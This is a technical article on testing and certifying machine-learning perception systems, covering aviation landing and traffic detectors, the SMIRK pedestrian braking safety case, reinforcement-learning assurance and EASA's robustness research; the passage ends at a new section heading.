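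The network can miss an aircraft, report one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place. The acceptable position error depends on the next component, the tracker, which is conventional software that links detections from successive images into tracks. Each track should correspond to one aircraft. The tracker in Daedalean's landing system adds a box to an existing track only if the box is close enough to the predicted position, and otherwise starts a new track. With such a rule, a badly placed box acts as a miss for the old track and may also create a false one, so the tracker's distance limit is a natural tolerance for the test.

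### What tracking does to the error rates

A single detection creates only a tentative track, which the traffic system does not show to the pilot. Further detections confirm it. If the network then misses the aircraft in a few images, the tracker extrapolates its movement, and it deletes the track only after too many misses. These rules remove brief false alarms and bridge short gaps in detection. Requiring more detections before confirmation reduces false tracks but delays the warning. Keeping a track alive for longer bridges more gaps but leaves the pilot relying on older information.

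Errors that persist from one image to the next can get through the tracker. During the FAA flight tests, the landing system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway. The river still looked like a runway in the next image, so requiring several detections did not prevent the error.

A simple model shows how much persistence matters. Suppose a detector misses its target in 1% of images, and the system fails if it misses five in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that a given image completes such a run is

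0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 10 billion. Now suppose the overall miss rate is still 1%, but after each miss there is a 90% chance that the detector also misses the next image. The chance becomes

0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7%, which is some 66 million times higher. The misses now come in runs that last ten images on average, with long stretches of correct detections between them.

This is more useful for a safety assessment when expressed per approach. An approach lasts about 90 seconds, or 540 images at six per second. The system would fail on about one approach in 19 million if misses were independent, and on about three in ten if they were persistent. The per-image miss rate is the same in both cases, so someone reading a test report that gave only this rate could not tell an excellent system from a useless one.

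Cima and colleagues give two reasons why a detector might fail on an image. The image may hit an isolated weak point of the network, where changing a single pixel would correct the output. Because the next image is slightly different, another failure is no more likely than usual. Alternatively, the aircraft may be in conditions for which training data are scarce or the task is intrinsically hard. These conditions usually last for many images, so the errors do too.

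The second kind can arise even if misses are independent within each condition. Suppose the detector never misses in 98% of conditions but misses half the images in the other 2%, such as when flying towards a low sun. The overall miss rate is again 1%, but the chance of five misses in a row is 0.02 × 0.5⁵, or about one in 1,600. If the glare hid the target completely, a faster camera would not help much, because it would just take more pictures of the glare in the same few seconds.

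### What the test set has to show about correlation

Engineers cannot measure how long errors last from a test set of shuffled single images. They need unbroken recordings of whole approaches or encounters, at the frame rate the system will use. From these they can measure how often one miss follows another and how long runs of misses last. They need the same measurements for false detections, and separate measurements for the conditions in which errors cluster.

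Position errors need similar treatment. The standard analysis of a Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated over time. If the extractor places the aircraft too low in every image of an approach, averaging its estimates will smooth the result without correcting the error. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the mean error is zero in separate parts of the operating space as well as overall.

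Correlation also reduces the evidence in a recording. For errors with the 90% persistence above, about 19 consecutive images contain as much information about the overall miss rate as one independent image. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,400 independent test examples for a margin of one percentage point. If they came from continuous video instead, they would contain only as much information as about 980 independent images.

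Counting approaches is safer than counting images when estimating how often the system fails. For the landing project, Daedalean recorded just over 40 approaches in Florida, which yielded about 20,000 images. Even if a system completed 40 independent approaches without failing, its true failure rate could be as high as 7% per approach, at 95% confidence. Approaches to the same runway on the same day are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

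Engineers can learn more from the data by measuring the network's errors in detail and then simulating many approaches with the tracker and filter included. This works only if the simulated errors last as long as the real ones and occur in the same conditions. Otherwise, the results still depend on the assumption that errors are independent, however many approaches are simulated.

### Failure conditions and assurance levels

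A functional hazard assessment lists possible failures and their severities. For the landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish false runways, missed runways, interrupted tracks, late detection and incorrect guidance. The system requirements set limits for each, such as the number of false detections per flight hour and the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a given number of seconds. The figures compared with these limits come from the analysis of correlated errors.

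Both reports consider using the system to advise a pilot and using it in a fully autonomous aircraft. The table lists the severities they assign to the main failures of landing guidance and traffic detection. A "threat" is another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure | Landing, pilot advice | Landing, autonomous | Traffic, pilot advice | Traffic, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function lost, with warning | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor; hazardous with a threat |
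| Function lost, no warning | Minor | Hazardous | Major; hazardous with a threat | Hazardous; catastrophic with a threat |
| Wrong output, recognised | Minor | Minor | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong output, not recognised | Major | Catastrophic | Major; hazardous with a threat | Catastrophic |

A silent loss of landing guidance is minor because the pilot can see that the guidance has gone and land visually. A silent failure of the traffic detector is more serious because an empty display looks the same whether no aircraft is nearby or the detector has missed one. Two networks with the same miss rate can therefore need very different evidence.

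The severities also depend on assumptions about pilots. Cima and colleagues assume that pilots stay as alert to other traffic as they would be without the system. If pilots rely on the display and look outside less, a missed aircraft becomes more dangerous even though the network has not changed. Tests of the network cannot check this assumption, so it needs separate evidence, such as simulator trials.

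Analysts then use fault trees to trace each failure back to its possible causes. The causes of a silent loss of landing guidance include several consecutive misses by the network, a lost track and a failure to prepare the image, together with a failure of the warning. The causes of unrecognised wrong guidance include a wrong runway width in the database and a pilot's selection of the wrong runway. The network's test results provide probabilities for only some branches. If the same glare could cause both a network error and a missing warning, analysts also cannot simply multiply the two probabilities.

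Balduzzi and colleagues derive the assurance levels from the severities. For pilot advice, they assign level D to runway detection, which the detector network performs, and level C to monitoring and to guidance, which includes the extractor. For autonomous landing, runway detection remains at D, but guidance and monitoring rise to A. The extractor would therefore need far stricter development if an autopilot used its output. EASA's initial refusal to accept machine learning at levels A and B would rule out this use for now.

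The public version of the traffic report omits the fault trees and assurance levels for confidentiality. It does state that the network, tracker and input checks together should have a high assurance level, and that adding an outside monitor should not lower that level.

### Whether a monitor can lower the demands on the network

That last point is controversial. ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft, proposes a design in which the complex function need not meet the highest level of assurance. A safety monitor tracks its behavior and, if necessary, a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function. Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to that level.

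A monitor is attractive because engineers can verify a small conventional program with established methods, while tests of a neural network cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an unhandled error occurs once in a million hours. The team could also retrain the network without rebuilding the whole safety argument, as long as the monitor still covered the new version's errors.

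Cima and colleagues describe a case where the design seems to work. A neural network steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional vision program's output conflicts with the network's. A third check detects unusual images, but the developers do not rely on it for safety. It helps that position is easy to measure without the network and that an aircraft on the ground can stop.

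Their objections concern harder tasks. First, a safe recovery may not exist. Stopping on an active runway can be dangerous, and an aircraft in the air cannot stop at all. Second, recognising the danger may be as difficult as the original task. To notice that the traffic detector had missed an aircraft, a monitor would have to find the aircraft itself. If a monitor can do that reliably, Cima and colleagues argue, it would be better to build that capability into the main system.

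They add that switching between controllers can itself cause unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor would only show when the network had failed, so a traffic detector could still keep switching itself off, which would be safe in a narrow sense but of little use to the pilot.

Daedalean has a commercial interest here, since it develops networks meant to be approved on their own evidence. The argument about recognising danger is still convincing for traffic detection, because the other aircraft may have no equipment that a simple monitor could use. It is weaker for landing guidance, where satellite navigation offers an independent check on position. But the landing system is partly meant as a backup for when satellite navigation fails, and the check is then unavailable.

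The two sides also agree on more than the dispute suggests. Cima and colleagues treat their own check for unfamiliar inputs as a run-time monitor and want developers to measure how often it fails. Balduzzi and colleagues call for an independent monitor to reduce the risk from unrecognised wrong guidance in an autonomous landing. The two sides disagree about how far a monitor can reduce the evidence required for the network. That depends on whether the monitor has an independent source of information about the danger and enough time to act on it. Cima and colleagues leave open whether applicants might eventually receive some credit for such monitors.

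### The flight tests in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated the landing system to the FAA on 31 March 2021. A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing, and two FAA staff had seats on board to observe. The programme consisted of two flights with 18 approaches, plus a final landing at the end of each flight. Only some of the runways had appeared in the training data. The pilot made sharp turns during some approaches and flew others at dusk.

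The aircraft carried a prototype whose check for unfamiliar inputs was switched off because it was unfinished. The computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds. The team compared the system's output with GPS positions, which it assigned an uncertainty of 10 metres, so the tests could not reliably reveal smaller position errors.

The first flight was in clear weather around midday. On the first approach, the system began giving guidance at about 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS path for most of the descent. On two approaches with sharp turns, it lost the runway for a few seconds. The software had to extrapolate the runway's position during the 1.4 seconds between detections, which was too long in fast turns. Balduzzi and colleagues expect faster hardware to make such losses very unlikely.

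Four approaches on the same flight were to a runway at Vero Beach that was not in the training data. Two went well. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. This was safer than guiding the aircraft to the wrong runway, but the system still failed to perform its function.

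The second flight began shortly before sunset. The system worked on all three approaches to another unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach, despite severe glare. On the first approach, it slightly underestimated both the distance and the height because the runway width in the database was wrong. If the width is 5% too small, for instance, the calculated distance and height will both be about 5% too small. The angle of descent depends on the ratio of height to distance, which hardly changes, so the angle stayed within 0.3° of the GPS value. Testing the network on labelled images would not have found the database error.

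As the light faded over the next seven approaches, guidance began at shorter distances, down from about 1.4 nautical miles but still above one mile. At the final landing, in light well below the specified limit, the detector did not find the runway. The FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway in the evening when the system could not detect it. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its images darker than the view from the cockpit.

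The flights revealed causes of failure that would not have been found with still images, such as slow processing, parallel runways and a wrong database entry. There were far too few flights to establish a failure rate. The system failed to provide guidance on two of seven approaches to unfamiliar runways. Even if those approaches were independent, the true failure rate could be between about 4% and 71%. If all 18 approaches had succeeded, the upper limit would still have been about 15%.

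### Certification

Daedalean set out its plans in an undated roadmap. The company applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate for the traffic detector, which would approve its installation as a change to an existing aircraft design. In April 2022, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued its equivalent, a certification review item. Daedalean aimed to have both systems certified at level C in 2023, with the landing system as an aid to the pilot. It planned to raise the landing system to level B in 2024 so that it could control the aircraft directly in an emergency.

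Those dates were targets, and the last completed step on the roadmap is from April 2022. The roadmap is not evidence that either regulator later approved a system. Because EASA's AI rules and the joint industry standard were still unfinished in early December 2026, an applicant for either system would need to agree project-specific conditions with the regulator. The planned step to level B would also conflict with EASA's initial restriction.

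## A pedestrian braking system: testing against written requirements

Daedalean kept the fault trees for its traffic detector confidential, so outsiders cannot trace its test results to a safety conclusion. Outsiders can do so for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that stops a car for pedestrians. Its developers, a group of Swedish companies and the research institute RISE, published the code, the images, the test results and a complete safety case for the learned part. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the work.

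SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. The simulated car has a radar and a camera that takes ten images a second. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the software passes the latest image to YOLOv5s, a widely used neural network with about 7.5 million weights, which draws a box around any pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes, the car brakes at full power.

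The team chose a very narrow ODD so it could finish a whole safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The road has no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### Who tests, and on which data

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Developers define the component's role in the system, write its safety requirements, prepare the data and train the model. The next stage is model verification, which corresponds to learning process verification in aviation, and the last is deployment.

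AMLAS divides the data differently from EASA. Developers use the development data for training and validation, and a separate internal test set to compare candidate models. Only independent testers receive the verification data, which therefore serve the same purpose as EASA's test data.

The testers must carry out at least one test or mathematical proof for every safety requirement, and should look closely at borderline inputs and known problem cases. They report how the model performed in the verification results, in terms a safety engineer can use. They also keep a verification log, where they explain why they chose each test and how they kept the data from the developers. For SMIRK, engineers from the company Infotiv led the verification and took no part in developing the model.

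The team generated its images using eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and used each one in only one data set. The team trained the detector on two men and a woman. The testers used a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios, crossing from either side at various angles or moving along the road towards or away from the car. For objects that should not trigger braking, the team used cylinders in the development data and cubes and pyramids in the verification data.

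Using different figures for training and testing keeps near-identical images from appearing in both. But the verification set's 208,884 images show only three people, so as evidence of how well the detector works on a new person, the set is closer to a sample of three than to one of 200,000.

### From the braking hazard to numerical limits

In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the result may well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

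The top-level safety requirement covers both hazards by requiring SMIRK to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To guard against ghost braking, the team turned the "only if" half into a requirement that the pedestrian recognition component reject false inputs unlike the training data. It then limited false positives to 0.1% per image within 80 metres. For the "if" half, it limited missed pedestrians to 7% within 50 metres. The limit for misses is 70 times looser, which fits the driver's ability to step in.

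The hazard explains why the limit on false positives is strict, but not why it is 0.1%. Borg and colleagues took their 93% detection requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted the limits on misses and false positives from earlier research. They checked that the system could meet the 93% figure, but did not calculate it from an acceptable accident rate.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how such a calculation could begin for a stop-sign detector. Analysts decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable and estimate how many signs the car will meet. They work out how many images of each sign the software needs and how much distance the car needs to stop. In the example, this leads to a requirement to detect signs correctly in 95% of images within 80 metres.

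Testers also need a rule for when a box counts as correct. SMIRK uses intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a detection. Two boxes of equal size score 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A box with a lower score counts as a false positive, even if there is a pedestrian inside it. Braking for that pedestrian would be the right response, so not every false positive in the model test would cause ghost braking.

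### Results against the requirements

The testers measured the detector alone and then together with the second network, the out-of-distribution detector. The table shows their results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
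| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the true detection rates because Borg and colleagues divide by all images within 80 metres, including about 5,900 without a pedestrian. The detector alone found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that show one, and the combination did so in 98.0%. Position errors were far below the 50 cm limit, with a median of 1 cm and a maximum of 12.8 cm.

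On its own, the pedestrian detector exceeded the limit on false positives. The developers had set its confidence threshold, the score above which it reports a pedestrian, to keep false positives at 0.1% on their validation images. The only shapes in those images were cylinders. The rate rose to 0.42% on the internal test data, which contained spheres and cones, and was 0.21% on the verification data. Borg and colleagues relied on the out-of-distribution detector, which was part of the design from the start, to bring the rate down to 0.015%.

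But the combination fails the limit on repeated misses as the team originally wrote it. Under that wording, the system may miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, and it did so in 2.3%. The paper's results table uses a limit of 3% instead, and on that basis Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement, although neither version did under the original wording.

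These repeated misses also show that errors cluster, as they can in landing guidance. If the combination's misses within 80 metres were independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share is six times as high.

### What the averages hide

The testers also reported results for parts of the data, called slices, which they chose for technical or fairness reasons. The table gives the share of pedestrians missed in each slice, calculated from the published counts.

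| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.19% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 16% | 22% |
| Male (construction worker) | 67,609 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
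| Female (businesswoman) | 67,569 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The detector alone missed 0.19% of pedestrians closer than 50 metres, or 165 images. It also missed 165 pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. These are almost certainly the same images, because a pedestrian in these scenarios can touch the edge of the picture only when close to the car. Nearly all the close-range misses therefore came from about 1% of the close-range images, where the detector missed one pedestrian in six. These pedestrians are entering or leaving the camera's view just in front of the car, when there is little time to brake. Borg and colleagues record the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour, but the overall miss rate still easily meets the requirement.

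The child appears to be the next weakest case mostly because of distance. With the out-of-distribution detector, 4,035 of the 4,329 misses occurred more than 80 metres away, where the child covers only a few pixels and the requirements do not apply. Within 80 metres, the combination missed the child in 0.6% of images.

The construction worker is a more serious problem, although the slice's 3.8% is close to the overall average. The detector alone missed the worker in 54 images. Adding the out-of-distribution detector raised this to 2,600, and all the additional misses were within 50 metres. The three figures appeared in identical scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the close-range images, or some 29,000. The combined system missed the worker in roughly 9% of these, above the 7% limit. The overall rate met the limit only because the system missed the other two figures far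 less often.

The label on this slice is also misleading. In the internal test data, where the man wore business casual clothes, the out-of-distribution detector added only ten misses, so the problem seems to lie with this particular male figure, not men in general. The scenarios also vary the direction in which pedestrians walk, but none of the slices separates them by direction, so the averages could hide poor performance on people walking straight towards the car.

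### How the out-of-distribution detector works

The second network is an autoencoder. One half compresses an image into 1,024 numbers, and the other half tries to rebuild the image from them. The team trained it on the development images, so it should rebuild similar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software measures the difference between the original and the copy as

e(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

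where xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the original, x̂ᵢ its value in the copy, and n the number of values. If e(x) is above the threshold of 0.004, the software rejects the object and does not brake. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the full range.

The team set the threshold to reject roughly as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set, which were the images with cylinders. Matching the numbers does not guarantee that the rejected images are the ones with cylinders, and cylinders may be easier or harder to recognise than other objects.

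The autoencoder worked better on the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape, than on the whole image, where the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. At close range, it still could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians. The team therefore switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away, which leaves SMIRK without this protection against ghost braking at those distances.

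On the verification data, the autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian within 80 metres. False positives at that range fell from 330 to 23, and the remaining 23 were pedestrians with badly fitting bounding boxes. However, the system also missed 2,762 more pedestrians, 92% of them the construction worker. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection can leave the driver without automatic braking for the rest of the encounter.

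### Where such detectors fit in verification

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the use of these detectors throughout development. Its example of an unfamiliar input inside the ODD is a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images, so a car's sign detector may not have learned it.

The construction worker is a similar case. Road workers belong to SMIRK's ODD, but none appeared in the development data. The autoencoder may have correctly flagged the worker as unfamiliar, but a check for unfamiliar inputs does not measure whether the main model is about to fail. Rejecting the worker was wrong, particularly as the pedestrian detector detected this figure with almost no difficulty.

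Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for the out-of-distribution detector at the start of development, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. Asking only for a "robust" detector is not enough. SMIRK has numerical limits for the combined system, but its requirement to reject unfamiliar inputs doesn't limit wrong rejections. If the team had required the autoencoder to reject no more than 1% of close-range images of any pedestrian type, it would have failed on the construction worker.

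Testers therefore need to verify such a detector separately, with results for each slice, and then test it together with the main model. The designers also have to decide what happens after the detector rejects an input. SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver, which is sensible if the rejected object is a traffic cone but dangerous if it is a person. Cima and colleagues raise the same difficulty with safe recovery for monitors.

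### Tests of the complete system

After testing the model, the team ran the whole braking system in the simulator. The pedestrian's type, position, distance, speed and direction, together with the car's speed, gave 2,430 possible combinations. Like EASA in LM-16, the team settled for covering every pair of values, which took 25 scenarios. Another 13 scenarios used simple shapes. The team then repeated the scenarios, randomly changing the numerical settings by up to 10%.

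SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second, too little for the brakes to have much effect. In the other, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second.

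The system braked in all four scenarios that featured the construction worker, but four successes are too few to rule out a problem that affects roughly one close-range image in eleven. Even if all 25 scenarios were a random sample, the true rate of failing to brake could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

### Does the evidence carry over to real roads?

The main objection to SMIRK's evidence is that it all comes from a simulator. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, and that they contain only what a script puts there. This matters most for false positives. The 0.015% rate was measured on cubes and pyramids in front of green fields, and the test provides no evidence about the dogs, bins, shadows and posters of people found on real roads.

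The radar is also simplified. Every pedestrian produces the same radar signal, and every shape produces the same simple spherical signal. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signals might have changed the results of the system tests. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators.

They therefore argue only that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK in its stated ODD. AMLAS requires testers to show that their test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate, and for SMIRK, both are the simulator. The project's code page, RISE's *SMIRK*, forbids any use in real vehicles. It also leaves compliance with ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, out of scope and assumes that the surrounding development meets the standard.

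Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to transfer to a real car, but think the work on data and deployment would have to change most. That seems right, and it means a manufacturer could reuse the structure of the safety case but not its error rates. Simulation would still be useful for scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a moving car. But the manufacturer would first have to run matching scenarios in the simulator and on a test track, and show that the detector fails in the same conditions and about as often in both. Borg and colleagues recommend such comparative studies.

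### What the road-vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 deals with parts that malfunction. A detector that misses a half-visible pedestrian may be working as built. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of hazard. The standard includes weaknesses in perception and foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

ISO 21448 separates known from unknown dangerous scenarios. Developers verify that the system meets its requirements in the known scenarios, then explore further conditions to find unknown ones and estimate how likely the system is to encounter those that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the function. SMIRK's tests mostly address known scenarios, because the team worked through a systematic grid. The team left automated searches for new failures to future work.

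In December 2024, ISO published a further specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, to extend both standards to AI. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level and sets no universal error limits, because applications differ too much. Each project has to make its own safety argument. The specification also covers the choice between virtual and physical testing, and safety analysis based on test results.

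Hawkins lists the specification's requirements for verification. Developers must provide evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and grounds for confidence that it has no unintended behaviour. They must test components alone where possible, and again after integration. Every component test needs a pass or fail criterion. Developers derive some tests from the written requirements, as with EASA's LM-10, and should also use boundary values and experience of likely errors.

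They must also tell the engineers responsible for the surrounding system about any requirement that the model does not fully meet, or meets only for some inputs. For SMIRK, the report would have to include the half-visible pedestrians and, based on the estimate above, the construction worker. The engineers could then add a wider camera or collect images of road workers.

Hawkins uses the stop-sign example to show how a test result can lead to this kind of change. The testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images and find that the model meets its accuracy requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. If the car might encounter thicker fog, the developers could improve the model or agree with the system engineers to restrict its use to lighter fog.

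### Reinforcement learning

AMLAS assumes that developers have a fixed set of labelled examples, but reinforcement learning has no such set because the program's own actions determine which situations it meets. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. This version replaces the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, which independent testers write and keep from the developers. The testers look for dangerous behaviour directly, because a program can collect a high reward while behaving in ways nobody wanted.

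The testers used a simulated delivery vehicle as their example. It must reach its goal before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. The testers ran 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Limit | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
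|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three limits from random starts but missed two near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise their plans for training and testing. The testers also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 further missions. The model's results agreed with the random tests and did not reveal the problem near the obstacle.

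Too few missions were tested to show whether the true rate of reaching the goal is above or below 60%. The margin of error is about four percentage points for the 60.8% measured over 500 missions, and about six points for the 57.6% measured over 250. The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time on each mission, but the testers reported an average. A vehicle that spent 10 time steps in unsafe zones on most missions and 60 on a few could have the same average of 15.5 and still break the requirement repeatedly.

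## A European research project: measuring robustness on aviation models

The verdict on the delivery vehicle depended on the conditions the testers chose. Robustness tests on images and speech have the same problem, because testers must decide how to alter the input and by how much. EASA's objectives on stability and robustness (LM-12 and LM-13) leave these details to the applicant.

EASA started a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet its more difficult objectives. The European Union funded it, and three partners carried it out over two years: Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, a company that sells software for checking neural networks. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), gives the partners' views and does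 not bind the agency.

The *MLEAP* executive summary, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, describes three tasks: assessing whether data are complete and representative, estimating how well a model generalises, and measuring its stability and robustness. The team worked with three aviation applications. The first transcribes radio messages between air traffic controllers and pilots, with a target of at most 10% wrong words. The second finds dents and lightning-strike marks in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third advises drones on avoiding collisions. The team also tried its methods on smaller public examples, including a crater classifier for a space lander.

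### Local robustness and ISO/IEC 24029

Local robustness is a property of a model around one particular input. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if every input x′ within a chosen distance δ gets the same answer:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

If a model outputs a quantity, such as a position, the output only has to stay within a tolerance ε, as in EASA's definition of stability. For images, testers often measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel, so every pixel can change slightly at once.

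As with EASA's stability condition, a robust model's unchanged answer may be wrong. Robustness is also meaningless without numbers. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) argue in *Machine Learning Robustness* that a robustness claim needs a stated range of changes and a permitted loss of performance. A spam filter can be allowed to lose more accuracy than a model that helps doctors make decisions.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. It calls robustness "stability" when the answer must stay the same and "sensitivity" when the answer may change within a tolerance. Belkacem and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC uses "robustness" for behaviour under both ordinary and adverse inputs, whereas EASA treats the two cases separately.

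Part 1 sets out a six-step process. Testers state their goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide whether the model is robust enough. If it isn't, they go back to whichever earlier step needs correcting. Testers have to specify the domain a stability criterion covers, and they can use the criterion to compare two models only if both perform the same task on the same domain. The process starts after training, so it does not cover the stability of the training, which EASA addresses in LM-11.

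### Random changes, worst cases and proofs

Testers can alter inputs at random or by a fixed procedure, such as blurring an image in steps, and measure how performance changes. They can also use a program to search for the most harmful alteration, or try to prove that no alteration within the chosen distance changes the output.

An invented example shows how much the results of random tests and searches can differ. Suppose a simple detector takes a grey patch of 50 by 50 pixels, multiplies each of the 2,500 brightness values by +1 or −1, adds up the results and reports a dent if the total is above zero. One image scores 500. Moving every pixel one brightness step up or down at random typically changes the score by about 50, because most of the changes cancel out. Fewer than one in 10^21 such random changes would make the detector miss the dent. But a search program can move every pixel by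 one step in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 2,500, and the detector no longer reports a dent.

A pass therefore means something different under each method:

- **Random changes:** if 1,000 random alterations of an image cause no failure, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate for such alterations below about 0.3%. That may be enough for sensor noise, which has no reason to line up against the model.
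- **Worst-case search:** if the search finds no failure, testers know only that this program failed to find one in the time they gave it. A better search might succeed. Any failure it does find is certain.
- **Formal proof:** a successful proof rules out every failure within the chosen distance of that one input. Many proof tools calculate a range that includes some outputs the model can never produce, so a model may be stable even when the proof fails.

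None of these results covers changes outside the chosen distance. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of adding sunglasses to a picture of a face. This changes some pixels greatly, so a proof about tiny changes to every pixel does not apply.

### Deriving the changes from the ODD

The crater classifier shows how much it matters which changes to the image are tested. The classifier decides whether a grey image shows a crater, so that the lander can avoid it. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. The classifier's ODD includes two kinds of camera defect. Radiation can leave streaks less than two pixels wide, and reflections in the lens can leave grey halos. In its report for EASA, the team tried to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same under several changes to the image.

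| Pixels allowed to change | Largest change in brightness | Images with proven stability |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 1 | 92% |
| All pixels | 2 | 12% |
| Pixels on a radiation streak | 15 | 99.8% |
| Pixels on a radiation streak | 255 | 50% |
| Pixels in a halo | 1 | 84% |
| Pixels in a halo | 10 | 33% |

The classifier would have failed a test that required stability when every pixel can change by two steps, but neither defect in the ODD changes all the pixels independently. Radiation can saturate a pixel completely, so the test for streaks has to cover the full range of brightness. The classifier would easily have passed a test limited to 15 steps, but over the full range the team could prove stability for only half the images (68% for one of the two classes and 25% for the other). The team concluded that it had not trained the network adequately on one of the classes.

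Even the full-range test does not cover the whole ODD, which allows any number of streaks anywhere in the image. A proof for one streak does not apply to a streak somewhere else, or to two at once. However, some of the images without a proof are probably stable. When the team used a less precise calculation for the one-step test on the same classifier, the share of images with a proof dropped from 92% to 86%.

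For tests that measure performance instead of proving stability, the team describes a general way to set the noise level. They increase the noise until performance becomes inadequate, and an expert then judges whether examples at that level are still realistic. The weakness of this approach is that the expert already knows where the model fails and may be tempted to call those inputs unrealistic. It is safer to set the range beforehand from measurements of the operating conditions. The kind of change must also be realistic. Rotating images, for instance, is a poor test for a fixed camera, because the sky never appears at the bottom of its pictures.

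### Blurred and noisy photographs of dents

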